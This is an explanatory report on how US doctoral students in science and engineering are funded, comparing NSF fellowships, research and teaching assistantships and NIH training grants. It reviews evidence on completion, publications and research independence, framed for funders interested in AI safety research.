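# Fellowships, research assistantships and training grants: how to fund doctoral students, with a view to AI safety

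## How doctoral students are paid, and why outcomes are hard to compare

Most doctoral students in science and engineering in the United States have their tuition and living costs covered for years, usually in one of four ways. A fellowship is money for a named student, who owes no work in return. A research assistantship is a job on a project run by the student's supervisor, who pays the wages from a research grant. The supervisor is the faculty member who directs the student's research, and many US sources use "advisor" or "principal investigator" instead. A training grant goes to a university program, which picks the students and must give them specified training. A teaching assistantship is pay from the university for teaching.

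Funders who want more researchers in AI safety, meaning research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, can give money to students through fellowships, to professors who hire students as research assistants, or to university programs through training grants. It would help them to know which kind of funding leads to more finished doctorates and better research. Universities know how each student is paid, but simply comparing fellows with research assistants is misleading, because their outcomes also depend on things that have little to do with the money.

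### The four mechanisms

The standard US fellowship is the Graduate Research Fellowship, which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, has run since 1952. Under the terms of the October 2026 competition, students apply directly to NSF with a plan for their research and study, and NSF expects to select about 1,500 of them. Each fellow gets three years of funding to use within five years. Each year of funding consists of a $37,000 stipend for the fellow and $16,000 for the university in place of tuition and fees. The university handles the payments, but the fellow can take the award to another university after the first year, and changing supervisors doesn't reduce the stipend. The fellow also proposes the topic, though the degree program has to match the field in the application and a faculty member has to agree to supervise. NSF requires no service or repayment. Some other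 fellowships do require service or deliverables, according to *Assistantships vs Fellowships*, a 2025 guide to grant budgeting from Colorado State University's grants office.

A research assistant is usually an employee. At Colorado State, the assistant earns a salary for specific work that mainly benefits the project or the university, whereas the training on a fellowship mainly benefits the fellow. The university receives the grant, but the supervisor runs it and in practice chooses whom to hire. The student's topic has to fit what the funder agreed to pay for. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scholarships and student aid costs* (2014), a university could charge a student's wages or tuition to an ordinary research grant only if the student was doing work necessary to that grant. The July 2026 text, in eCFR's *Scholarships, student aid costs, and tuition remission*, still allows fellowships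 only on federal awards whose purpose is training.

In 2021, 69% of full-time graduate researchers with federal support got it indirectly, out of a larger grant to their university, according to *STEM*, an April 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The university sets their pay, and the median across 48 large research universities was about $36,000 in the 2025 academic year, close to the NSF stipend. A university job can be worth more than a fellowship, because some universities give health insurance or leave to employees but not to fellows.

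An assistantship lasts as long as the grant has money and the supervisor keeps the student on. A student who changes supervisors loses the old grant's funding, and the new supervisor may have no money to replace it. MIT created a program to address this. *Phase I Proposal* (Barnhart, Chandrakasan and colleagues, 2022) aimed to let students leave unhealthy research groups "without worry of financial burden or fear of retaliation". Under the terms in MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support*, a doctoral student in unresolved conflict with an advisor can get up to one semester of funding from the department while looking for a new group, without having to prove the conflict. The department should provide this as a fellowship where possible, because fellowships are the most flexible funding. The old supervisor can still ask for a handover, normally limited to 15 hours a week for up to four weeks.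 MIT's guarantee suggests that tying pay to a supervisor's grant makes it harder for students to leave, but it doesn't measure how many students elsewhere stay because they cannot afford to go.

The main US model for a training grant is the T32 of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. The university applies for a renewable grant of up to five years. NIH expects the program to offer coursework, research under trained mentors and career advice, and to have a plan for removing faculty who continue to mentor badly. The program's director selects and appoints the students, whom NIH calls trainees, and NIH's *Eligibility* policy defines their stipend as support for living costs rather than pay for services. Trainees must do full-time research training, generally 40 hours a week, on a topic within the program's area. Appointments normally run for 12 months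 at a time. A student can hold several, but NIH's *Period of support* sets a limit of five years of NIH training money, including individual fellowships. Because the program holds the grant, a trainee can in principle keep the stipend when moving to another supervisor on the program's faculty, but loses it when moving to another university.

Teaching assistantships provide much of the remaining funding. The university usually pays, the department chooses the assistant and assigns the teaching, and the appointment tends to follow the academic calendar. Because the pay is not tied to a research topic or a supervisor's grant, a student can change supervisors without losing it. However, teaching leaves the student less time for research.

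### How many students each mechanism supports

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), NSF's statistical office, counts students by their main form of support every fall. In NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, which covers science, engineering and health in 2024, research assistantships were the main support of 22.9% of students, teaching assistantships of 14.5%, fellowships of 8.5% and traineeships of 2.0%. (A traineeship is a student's place on a training grant.) These shares look low because more than half of the 596,638 students were studying for a master's degree, and 68.6% of the master's students paid for themselves. The 274,601 doctoral students give a better idea of how doctorates work:

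| Main support of full-time doctoral students, fall 2024 (%) | Research assistantship | Teaching assistantship | Fellowship | Traineeship | Own money | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All science, engineering and health | 41.5 | 23.5 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Computer and information sciences | 44.1 | 25.7 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 47.1 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
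| Engineering | 56.7 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 17.8 | 57.4 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Social sciences | 15.0 | 38.1 | 22.6 | 2.6 | 11.9 | 9.8 |

How doctoral students are paid depends heavily on their field. Mathematics students typically teach, while engineering students typically work on research grants. Nearly six in ten doctoral traineeships were in biology, while computer science, where much AI safety research is done, had 310 nationwide.

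NCSES also surveys people as they finish their doctorates. In its *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 57.7% of people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 named a research assistantship or traineeship as their main support, 15.9% a teaching assistantship, and 14.9% a fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant. The 57.7% is well above the 44.1% in the table, but the two numbers measure different things. Graduates look back over a whole degree, and the category they choose also includes internships and other assistantships. For the fall count, universities report each student's largest source of support at that time, as the questionnaire in NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering (GSS)* shows. The *GSS* (2026) lists difficulty in reporting financial support among the survey's likely sources of error.

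A bigger problem with "main support" is that most doctoral students have several sources or mechanisms of support, even within a single academic year, according to NCSES's *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support*, 85.1% of people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 had been research assistants at some point, 77.0% had been teaching assistants, and 57.0% had held a fellowship or scholarship. At least 62% must therefore have been both research and teaching assistants, and at least 19% must have had all three kinds of support.

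Together with the main-support figures, this means that roughly three in four computer scientists who had ever held a fellowship or scholarship gave some other source as their main one. A study that sorts students by main support will classify most of these people as research assistants. Even an NSF fellow, with three years of funding, needs another source for the rest of a five-year doctorate. "Fellowship" is also a loose term in these statistics, since most fellowships come from the student's own university rather than a national competition.

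### Why raw comparisons mislead

Even if the labels were accurate, fellows would still differ from research assistants in ways that affect their careers, such as citizenship. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold an NSF fellowship or a T32 traineeship, yet about 60% of people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 were on temporary visas. Of these visa holders, 11.4% had a fellowship or similar award as their main support, against 20.0% of citizens and permanent residents. Comparing fellows with assistants in computer science therefore partly compares citizens and permanent residents with visa holders, who face different rules about where they can work afterwards.

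Differences between fields also make outcomes hard to compare. NSF's *Are Forms of Financial Support and Employment Choices* (1998), an early comparison of careers by main form of support, cautioned that the patterns might partly reflect how forms of support are spread across fields and where people in each field find jobs. A student who makes slow progress may also use up a fellowship and finish as a teaching assistant, so that the delay determines how the student's support is classified. Surveys of new doctorate recipients also leave out students who quit.

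The hardest difference to remove is the one funders create on purpose by choosing the best applicants. In an invented example with 100 fellows and 100 research assistants, the type of funding has no effect on completion, meaning whether a student who starts a doctorate earns it (researchers usually count up to ten years). Well-prepared students finish 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time. If 80 of the fellows are well prepared but only 30 of the assistants are, then on average 74 fellows and 59 assistants will finish, a gap due entirely to selection.

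- Fellows who finish: 80% of 80 plus 50% of 20, or 64 + 10 = 74.
- Assistants who finish: 80% of 30 plus 50% of 70, or 24 + 35 = 59.

The fellows come out 15 percentage points ahead, although the fellowship did nothing for them. This is a selection effect: a difference in outcomes that exists because stronger students win the award. In general,

*raw gap = effect of the award on its winners + gap that would have existed without the award.*

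In the example, the 15 points are 0 + 15. In real data, researchers can see only the total, because nobody can observe how the same winners would have done without the award. They have to estimate that from other people's outcomes.

Congress required a comprehensive study of graduate student funding by August 2023, but GAO found that NSF had not undertaken it as of March 2026.

### Matching, regression discontinuity and instrumental variables

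Matching means comparing funded and unfunded students who are alike on recorded traits, such as field, university, citizenship and undergraduate grades. In the example, a researcher who knew each student's preparation would compare well-prepared fellows with well-prepared assistants (80% against 80%) and the rest with the rest (50% against 50%), and would find no gap. Matching fails when the trait that matters isn't recorded. NSF's reviewers read reference letters and research plans that a researcher working from grades doesn't see, and the qualities they find there may also help students complete a doctorate. Matched comparisons of winners and losers therefore tend to overstate the award's benefit, even when students are matched on many traits.

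Regression discontinuity compares applicants just above and just below a funder's cutoff score. If every application gets a score and money runs out at 80, an applicant with 81 and one with 79 are nearly the same, and a slightly more generous reviewer could have swapped them. A sudden jump in later outcomes at the cutoff is good evidence that the award caused it. The design works only if nobody can fine-tune the cutoff and nothing else important changes at the same score. It also needs many applicants near the cutoff, and its results apply only to them, not to the star candidate whom every reviewer would have funded. Real cutoffs are often blurred. NSF, for instance, considers applicants' academic level and geography as well as reviewers' judgments of merit.

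An instrumental variable is an outside factor that affects students' outcomes only by changing which funding they get. Suppose Congress suddenly pays for many more fellowships in chemistry. Students who enter that year are 20 percentage points more likely to hold one than students who entered the year before, and 2 points more likely to finish. If the extra fellowships are the only reason for the improvement, they raised completion by 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points among the students whose funding they changed. If the same budget also paid for new laboratories, or attracted better applicants to chemistry, that estimate would be wrong, and researchers cannot rule this out from the data alone. Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors, so these estimates often have wide margins of error. The same division can be used when scoring above a cutoff raises the chance of an award without guaranteeing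 it.

### Displacement

Even a perfect comparison would not show what the funder's money bought, because applicants who miss a fellowship rarely go without pay. Suppose a professor has set aside grant money for a student, who then wins an NSF fellowship. The student's income rises only slightly, from about $36,000 to $37,000, but the professor can now use the grant money to hire a second student or buy equipment. This effect is called displacement, because the new award replaces money the student would have had anyway and frees that money for another use.

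Displacement can make an award look weaker or stronger than it was. A fellow's own record may show no benefit even though the money freed by the award pays for an extra researcher in the laboratory, whom a study of fellows would miss. Or the fellow may do well and the funder take the credit, while the freed money goes to work the funder has no interest in. Rules also limit how the freed money can be used. A federal research grant, for example, cannot simply become another fellowship, because its students must do work the grant requires.

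NIH does not let a university use a training grant solely to pay stipends to students who do research, and the university's application must describe how the program will improve the training available. These rules secure some extra training, but the stipends can still replace pay that the same students would have drawn from their supervisors' grants. The value of any award therefore depends on how each student would have been funded without it.

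## The NSF Graduate Research Fellowship: winners and honorable mentions

The NSF fellowship is unusually easy to study because NSF publishes the names of strong applicants it did not fund, whom it calls honorable mentions. They wanted the same award and mostly attended the same universities as the winners, so comparing fellows with them gives a better estimate of the money's effect than comparing fellows with doctoral students in general. Studies that compare the two groups find that fellows finish their doctorates slightly more often and publish somewhat more, though some of that advantage may exist because the winners were stronger applicants to begin with.

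### How NSF chooses fellows

Panels of scientists and engineers read the applications, including the reference letters, and judge each applicant's intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. According to *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014), the panels in the years studied put the applicants they recommended most highly in a top group and other applicants worth funding in a second group. NSF then made the final decisions. Applicants in the second group who did not get a fellowship received an honorable mention. NSF hired NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to carry out the evaluation.

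Slightly more than half of the fellows from 1994 to 2011 came from the top group. The rest came from the second, so they had the same panel rating as the honorable mentions. NSF's choices within the second group seem to have depended on more than academic promise, since one of the program's goals is to bring more women and minorities into science. In the 1994 to 1998 competitions, women made up 60% of second-group fellows and 23% of honorable mentions. By 2009 to 2011, the shares were 53% and 47%.

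The stipend rose from $15,000 in 2000 to $32,000 when the evaluation appeared, and about 17% of applicants were winning. Even so, a third of the fellows from 2009 to 2011 told Bartolone and colleagues that their field had more desirable fellowships, as did half of those in computer science. Most who said so cited larger stipends. Fewer than 3% of winners in those years turned the award down, usually for a better-paid fellowship. None gave a research or teaching assistantship as the reason, so students who could choose preferred the fellowship to an assistantship.

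### Matching fellows with honorable mentions

The most detailed study of what happened to both groups is *Training across the academy*, by Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021). They took the published lists for 1995 to 2005 and matched each fellow with up to two honorable mentions of the same gender who had attended the same type of undergraduate college and studied the same field at the same graduate university. NSF had recognized the matched students in the same year or close to it.

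The researchers then collected dissertation records, publications and first jobs, and matched the students again on a longer list of traits, including whether they had published before the award. After dropping students with extreme publication records, they had 1,836 fellows and 1,842 honorable mentions across engineering, the life sciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and the social sciences and psychology. They followed each student's publications from five years before the award to ten years after it.

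For completion and first jobs, the study estimates how much more likely fellows were to reach each outcome, after adjusting for traits of the student, department and university. For publications, it compares the change in each fellow's record after the award year with the change among matched honorable mentions. This comparison removes any fixed difference between students that already showed in their publications.

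### Completion and first jobs

The table gives the raw rates and the adjusted estimates. The ranges are 95% margins of error, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Fellows (%) | Honorable mentions (%) | Adjusted difference (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the doctorate | 87 | 82 | +2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| First job: postdoctoral position | 47 | 41 | +5.7 | 2.2 to 9.2 |
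| First job: academic research | 54 | 48 | +4.3 | 0.6 to 8.0 |
| First job: any research | 86 | 87 | −1.2 | −3.7 to 1.3 |
| First job: tenure-track post | 11 | 11 | −1.0 | −3.4 to 1.4 |

Fellows were more likely to complete their doctorates, but adjustment halves the difference. Taken at face value, the adjusted difference means one extra doctorate for every 40 fellowships. Most of the other 39 fellows would have finished anyway.

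The completion estimate may be too low because it seems to leave out many of the students who dropped out, whom a fellowship might have kept. The estimate is adjusted for whether the student and supervisor have the same gender, so it can only include students whose supervisor is known. Dissertation records were a main source of supervisors' names, and students who quit leave no dissertation. About 92% of students with a known supervisor finished, compared with 85% of the whole sample.

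The award seems to have affected where people did research more than whether they did it. Fellows went into postdoctoral positions and universities more often, but the two groups were about equally likely to take a research job of some kind. Whether a postdoctoral position is a success depends on the field and the funder's aims, since it can lead to a faculty post or to a few years of low pay before the same industry job. The study records only the first job after the doctorate, when few people in most sciences have reached the tenure track, so it cannot rule out a later effect on faculty careers.

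### Publications and work with the supervisor

The study's main measure of output, "author-weighted publications", rose by 0.029 among fellows compared with honorable mentions, or about 11% of the sample average of 0.26. This measure is a poor guide to how much anyone published, because Graddy-Reed and colleagues define it as a student's number of articles divided by the total number of authors on them. Ten articles with four authors each score 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, the same as a single article with four authors. The score goes up when a student publishes for the first time or works in smaller teams. Social scientists and psychologists had the fewest articles in the sample, about three each, and the highest average score.

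The plain counts are easier to interpret. Averaged over the ten years after the award, fellows had published about 0.6 more articles than honorable mentions. The gap widened as articles accumulated, and by the end fellows had published 5.9 on average and honorable mentions 4.6. The result also holds when the count includes conference papers, which matter more than journal articles in much of computer science. Fellows' articles each drew about 4.5 more citations over five years, on an average of 32. The fellow was first author on nearly half of the extra articles, which in laboratory sciences usually means that the student did most of the work.

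Among the most prolific tenth of students in each division, fellows had no more author-weighted publications than honorable mentions, although there was weak evidence that fellows' articles drew more citations. Graddy-Reed and colleagues conclude that the fellowship's benefits come from average students rather than stars. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because they defined the top tenth by publications up to the end of the study, and 12% of fellows reached it, compared with 7% of honorable mentions. If the award lifted some fellows into the top tenth, a comparison within that group would miss the benefit. The comparison also covers only 184 students.

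Publication records offer little evidence that fellowships lead students to work alone, a common worry because fellows don't need a supervisor's money. The award raised the chance that a student had published with the supervisor by 4.2 percentage points. Fellows also wrote slightly more joint articles, though joint work remained about the same share of their output.

The researchers repeated the analysis on students whose supervisors had advised both a fellow and an honorable mention, which reduces the risk that the results reflect fellows choosing more collaborative supervisors. In this smaller sample of 885 students, the award raised the chance of a joint publication by 7.4 percentage points. But the number of joint articles no longer differed reliably between fellows and honorable mentions, so fellows' extra output does not seem to come mainly from working more with the supervisor. Co-authorship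 is also a rough measure of training, because a supervisor can sign a paper after little teaching or teach a student well without co-writing one.

### Life scientists, men and women

An earlier study, *The Effect of R&D Investment on Graduate Student Productivity* (Ross, Graddy-Reed and Lanahan, 2018), compared 562 fellows and honorable mentions in the life sciences only, when the award was worth $91,000 over three years. It found a positive but limited effect of about two-thirds of a publication over ten years. The gain came from students who had published nothing before applying. Perhaps students who already know how to publish a paper benefit less from extra time, or already have a supervisor who provides it.

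The gain among life scientists also went mainly to men. In *Funding for the Future*, Graddy-Reed and Lanahan (2018) estimated almost no effect on women's output, and their 2019 follow-up with Jonathan Eyer found a benefit for men but no evidence of one for women. If this held everywhere, fellowships would widen the publication gap between men and women, even if equal numbers of each won them.

In the NORC evaluation, which covers all of NSF's fields, Bartolone and colleagues found no difference between the fellowship's effects on women's and men's later careers, including their publications. The raw gap in completion rates between women with a fellowship and women with an honorable mention varied by cohort. Among second-group applicants, women with a fellowship were 7 points more likely to finish in the 1994 to 1998 cohorts, but about 1 point less likely in the 1999 to 2004 cohorts. *Impacts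 of the NSF-GRFP on Underrepresented Minorities' Educational and Early Career Outcomes* (Hoffer, 2015) used the same survey and found that the fellowship affected minority students much as it affected others, except that they applied for fewer patents after graduate school. The finding that only men gain is therefore best treated as a result about life scientists, and it needs to be replicated.

### The NORC evaluation

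NSF gave Bartolone and colleagues the panel ratings, which the later studies lacked, so they could compare honorable mentions with fellows from the same second group and leave out the top-rated fellows. In 2012 they surveyed 7,014 fellows and 3,199 honorable mentions from the 1994 to 2011 competitions, and 78% of the people they contacted replied. To make the groups more alike, they used a form of matching in which they estimated each applicant's chance of winning from background information and gave more weight to people who resembled the other group.

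Within ten years of starting, 81.6% of second-group fellows and 77.9% of honorable mentions had completed a doctorate. After weighting, the evaluators found a statistically significant benefit of 0.44, which they called medium-sized. This number is hard to interpret, but it is more likely a difference in log odds, the usual scale for modeling yes-or-no outcomes, than in ordinary standard deviations, which would imply a gap of about 18 percentage points, far more than the raw 3.7. A log-odds difference of 0.44 would be about 7 points, still larger than the 2.5 that Graddy-Reed and colleagues found. Fellows who finished took as long as honorable mentions who finished, so the benefit came from fewer people quitting rather than from faster degrees.

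The raw gaps vary a lot by field:

| Doctorate within ten years (%) | Second-group fellows | Honorable mentions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 77.7 | 61.6 | +16.1 |
| Engineering | 72.6 | 61.2 | +11.4 |
| Geosciences | 82.9 | 72.0 | +10.9 |
| Psychology | 92.5 | 86.7 | +5.8 |
| Social sciences | 77.9 | 73.4 | +4.5 |
| Physics and astronomy | 86.0 | 84.5 | +1.5 |
| Mathematics | 83.0 | 82.3 | +0.7 |
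| Life sciences | 88.7 | 89.1 | −0.4 |
| Chemistry | 92.2 | 93.2 | −1.0 |

The gap in computer science is the most interesting for AI safety funders, and it has a plausible explanation. Computer scientists and engineers can leave for well-paid jobs, often with a master's degree, so guaranteed funding may matter more to them than to chemists, nearly all of whom finish. But the figures are too uncertain to rely on. None of the field gaps is statistically significant by itself, and the evaluators tested whether the fellowship's effect on completion differed by field and found no evidence that it did. The rates also count people who only ever wanted a master's degree as not completing a doctorate. Top-group fellows in computer science finished less often (71.0%) than second-group fellows, which suggests that these rates can vary a lot by chance.

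Fellows reported slightly more freedom to choose their research projects and slightly less training than honorable mentions did. The average fellow rated opportunities for training in research lower than about 54% of honorable mentions did. Fellows also reported less instruction in research, teaching, industry and policy combined. A likely reason, according to interviews with university staff, is that fellows missed out on the large, complex projects on which research assistants learn, except in departments where every student joins a laboratory. The evaluators suggested that NSF consider loosening its limits on assistantships during the funded years.

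This is consistent with the co-authorship results, because a fellow can write a paper with the supervisor and still miss the daily work of a large project. Fellows don't seem to have felt cut off, since their attitudes to faculty and other students were about the same as those of honorable mentions. Bartolone and colleagues summarize a 2002 evaluation of fellows from 1979 to 1993, in which only 6% named isolation as a problem and about a fifth regretted having fewer chances to teach.

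During graduate school, second-group fellows gave more talks at international meetings than honorable mentions but published no more journal articles. After graduate school, the fellows published more, won more grants and served on more committees and review panels. Graddy-Reed and colleagues, by contrast, found that publications diverged about three years after the award, when most students were still working on their degrees. If the fellowship helps mainly by freeing time for research, the extra articles should start to appear during the doctorate or soon after. A benefit that appears only later could come from the prestige of the award, from fellows being more likely to stay in universities, or from differences between the groups that existed before the award.

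Faculty and administrators also described displacement, in which a fellow's award freed department money to support other students. If some of that money went to honorable mentions in the same department, this benefit might even make the fellowship look less effective when fellows are compared with honorable mentions.

### Hidden differences between the groups

Graddy-Reed and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that much of the fellows' advantage existed before the award. First, they argue that luck must play a large part in who wins, because students so early in their careers are hard to tell apart. Applicants submit a short research plan, a personal statement, transcripts and letters, much less than NSF asks of established scientists. Second, they show that fellows and honorable mentions had almost identical publication trends before the award.

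The second point is weaker than it looks because only 7% of the matched students had published anything before the award. Both trends were therefore bound to be low and flat, and we can't tell from them whether one group had better ideas or stronger letters. The researchers also had no panel ratings. Their fellows include people from the top group, while all their honorable mentions come from the second, so the study partly compares applicants the panels preferred with those they didn't.

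Repeat applicants bias the comparison further in the fellows' favor. Some students get an honorable mention, apply again and win. Graddy-Reed and colleagues removed these students from the sample, and the NORC evaluation counted them as fellows. Either way, the honorable mention group loses some of the students who persisted and improved the most.

Another difference, however, favors the honorable mentions. In the NORC survey, 72% of them were already in graduate school when NSF recognized them, compared with 59% of second-group fellows. Students who have already begun a doctorate have passed some of the early hurdles, and they have a head start in studies that count from the award year, as the publication study does.

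The panel ratings offer a rough check on how much hidden quality could matter. Top-group and second-group fellows both had the money, so the difference in their completion rates roughly shows how well the panels' judgment predicts completion. The difference was small, with 83.8% of the top group completing against 81.6% of the second. People within the second group should differ even less in promise, unless NSF's final choices drew on something the panels' ratings missed. This suggests that selection does not explain everything in the NORC results. But the effects are also small, so a hidden advantage of 2 points would cancel most of the 2.5-point gain in the matched study.

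Older studies had similar results. According to Bartolone and colleagues, a 1993 study by Chapman and McCauley compared second-group applicants from 1967 to 1976 and found that winning raised completion in most fields. In the 2002 evaluation, 65% to 69% of second-group fellows finished within eleven years, compared with 63% to 65% of honorable mentions. Across four decades of applicants, fellows finished at higher rates, usually by a few percentage points. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but in all of these studies the fellows may have been slightly stronger applicants.

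### What the fellowship replaced

Even if the groups were identical, the comparison would not show whether a fellowship is better than a research assistantship, because Graddy-Reed and colleagues did not collect records of how each honorable mention was paid. They assumed that these students held research or teaching assistantships, since this is the usual arrangement and their survey responses were consistent with it. They also point out that only one of the 562 students in the life-science study had won a competitive award from NIH. But that count excludes fellowships from the student's own university, which a top department might well offer to a student with an honorable mention.

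The study therefore compares three years of NSF money with an unknown mix of research assistantships, teaching assistantships and university fellowships. If most of the benefit came from not having to teach, a research assistantship might have helped just as much. One supervisor in the survey thought fellows published more than they would have as teaching assistants, and extra research time should matter most in that comparison.

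The fellowship is also prestigious, and Graddy-Reed and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the prestige from the effect of the money. Honorable mentions get some recognition too, but a fellowship looks better on a postdoc application. A less famous funder could offer the same stipend and freedom without having the same effect on careers.

The results may also not apply to other kinds of students. The program excludes students on visas, and about 95% of fellows and honorable mentions attended universities with very high research activity. Even without the fellowship, 78% of honorable mentions finished within ten years, compared with national rates of 55% to 64% in the main science and engineering fields in a 2008 study. Students at greater risk of dropping out might gain more from secure funding, or they might need help that money alone doesn't provide.

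### The program since 2025

NSF doubled the number of awards to 1,000 a year in 1991 and again to about 2,000 in 2010. The number has recently swung much faster, falling sharply in 2025 and then reaching a record of nearly 2,600 in 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*. NSF expects to make 1,500 awards in 2027, about 42% fewer than in 2026.

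Researchers could eventually use these swings as an instrumental variable, which would be a better test than any study so far, because some students who miss out in 2027 would have won with the same application in 2026. They would have to account for changes in who applies and wait until the early 2030s for most of the students to finish.

NSF now requires applicants to have completed less than one academic year of graduate study, whereas second-year students could apply in the years that NORC studied. Reviewers will have less graduate work to judge, and students who find a research topic after their first year will be too late to apply. NSF has also narrowed the list of eligible fields. In September 2026, the American Political Science Association and other organizations protested against the removal of STEM education and several major social science disciplines (APSA, 2026). The solicitation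 that NSF posted in August still sets an October deadline for the social sciences, so not all of them are excluded.

The White House proposed deep cuts to the program in its budget requests for 2026 and 2027, according to Zhang. But in July 2026, its Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Science: A New Golden Age*, which presents the fellowship as a success story and proposes expanding it, which would give students more portable federal money. NSF has since announced a series of programs to support the report's goals, but its August solicitation for the fellowship itself cut the number of awards by 1,100 from the year before.

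## How much research freedom each mechanism gives the student

A common argument for fellowships is that they make students more independent, but "independence" can mean at least three things. It can mean that students are free to choose their research topic, that they can leave a supervisor without losing funding, or that they have learned to run a project alone, from finding a question to publishing the answer. A funder can provide the first two through the terms of an award, but the third is a skill that students usually have to learn from someone who already has it.

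### What the rules allow

On paper, the main US mechanisms differ as follows:

| Mechanism | Choosing the topic | Leaving a supervisor | Learning to run a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF fellowship | Fellow proposes it, within an eligible field | Stipend continues | Supervisor certifies a yearly development plan |
| Research assistantship | Has to fit the supervisor's grant | Pay ends unless the new supervisor has money | Paid work has to relate to the degree |
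| T32 traineeship | Has to fit the program's area | Stipend can continue with another supervisor in the program | Program has to provide training |
| Teaching assistantship | Pay sets no limit | Pay continues | No research training comes with the pay |

An NSF fellow's freedom has some limits. Matthews (2026) explains in *NSF GRFP*, a guide for fellows at Georgia Tech, that fellows must stay in the field named in their application for the first year but can then switch to another eligible field. They must also make satisfactory progress. The supervisor signs the fellow's annual report, and a fellow who doesn't submit one may lose the award, according to NSF's *GRFP Webinar* (2026). A university official can sign for a fellow who is between supervisors, which makes it harder for a former supervisor to block the funding.

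For research assistants, the federal rules in eCFR also require the paid work to relate to the student's degree. Another rule, which NADO (2024) reprints in a guide to grant costs, describes students on research grants as "both trainees and employees". The paid work and the dissertation can therefore be the same project. An assistant who would have chosen that project anyway gives up little freedom, but one with a different idea has to find other funding or drop it.

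### Leaving a supervisor

Supervisors have power over students even when they don't pay them. *Reimagining STEM Graduate Education* (Pomeroy, 2025), a draft paper for a National Academies summit, points out that the supervisor is usually the dominant voice on the dissertation committee and in effect decides when the student has done enough to graduate. Supervisors also decide the order of authors on papers, write recommendation letters and introduce students to employers. A fellowship doesn't change any of this, so a fellow who can afford to leave a supervisor may still lose a lot by doing so.

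In a preliminary survey of engineering students, described in the conference poster *REF* (2026), 60% had changed laboratories or universities during their doctorate or seriously considered it. Unhappy students may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

*Beyond attrition* (2026) surveyed 269 engineering doctoral students at 26 US universities. Students who had a worse relationship with their supervisor were more likely to be considering leaving the program and to have taken steps toward changing laboratories, such as looking up the rules or talking to another professor. The quality of the relationship explained about 12% of the variation in how seriously students were considering leaving.

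The researchers also list obstacles to moving that earlier studies had identified. A student's pay may come from the supervisor's grants, other professors may not want to take a colleague's student, and students fear retaliation if a move falls through. International students tend to be more cautious because their visa status depends closely on their funding. Portable funding removes only the financial obstacle. It might help international students most, but those on temporary visas would need a funder other than NSF. The survey didn't compare fellows with assistants, so it cannot show whether fellows leave bad supervisors more often.

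### What students say about their funding

Denton, Chasen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Actions and Agentic Perspectives Among Fellowship-Funded Engineering Doctoral Students*, interviewed 23 US engineering doctoral students about what fellowship funding let them do. A fellowship had been each student's main funding for at least one semester. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, some chosen in advance. Fellows described more flexibility in their projects, their choice of supervisor and their personal lives. Some had changed supervisors when they needed to, done internships or visited other laboratories. Fellows also described better access to equipment, people and research experience, contrary to the worry that they lose these things by not working on a grant.

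Denton and colleagues concluded that even with their own funding, fellows need their supervisor's support, and that their freedom also depended on their finances and on when the fellowship came. Multi-year fellowships from outside the university gave students more control than the university's own fellowships. This makes sense, because a student with one funded year will soon need the supervisor's grant again. The researchers interviewed only fellows, so the study can show what kinds of choices a fellowship opens up, but not how many more choices fellows have than assistants.

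Fellowships look worse in a larger survey from fall 2019. It covered 719 doctoral students in science, engineering and mathematics, mostly in large and highly ranked US programs, who had completed at least one year. Of these, 302 were mainly research assistants, 154 were teaching assistants, 147 had fellowships from their university and 116 had fellowships from outside it. The students rated how much their main funding had helped them develop four kinds of skills. The table compares each group's odds of reporting strong development with those of research assistants, after adjusting for traits such as field, year of study, citizenship and membership of a research group.

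| Skill | Outside fellowship | University fellowship | Teaching assistantship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Teamwork and project management | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Training and mentoring peers | 0.31 | No clear difference | 1.88 |
| Communication | 0.42 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Numbers below 1 mean that students were less likely than research assistants to report strong development of a skill. For example, if half of the research assistants reported strong development in teamwork and project management, 0.27 would mean that about 21% of outside fellows did.

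The survey asked students to rate what they had learned *because of their funding*, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Most fellows also worked with others, as 97% of outside fellows belonged to a research group, compared with 93% of research assistants. A fellow who learned to manage projects in that group could truthfully say the fellowship had nothing to do with it, while an assistant, who is paid for work in the group, could credit the funding. The students also judged their own skills, and the survey's response rate is unknown.

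Still, the result fits the NORC evaluation, in which NSF fellows also reported slightly less training. The 2019 survey paper suggested that funders require universities to set up development plans for fellows. NSF already requires fellows' supervisors to certify that such a plan exists and that they review it every year, but this doesn't show that the student is getting much help.

### Autonomy during the doctorate and later careers

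Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 supervising professors and their 791 doctoral students in Japanese life-science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. This would make sense if students learn to run projects by running them and make more mistakes at first.

Shibayama argues that this creates a conflict of interest. The supervisor bears the short-term loss but generally gains nothing from the student's later success, so many supervisors have a reason to keep students on assigned tasks. Some recover the loss through students' labor or the reputation that former students bring them, but this typically happens when students explore only a narrow range of topics, which makes their work less original.

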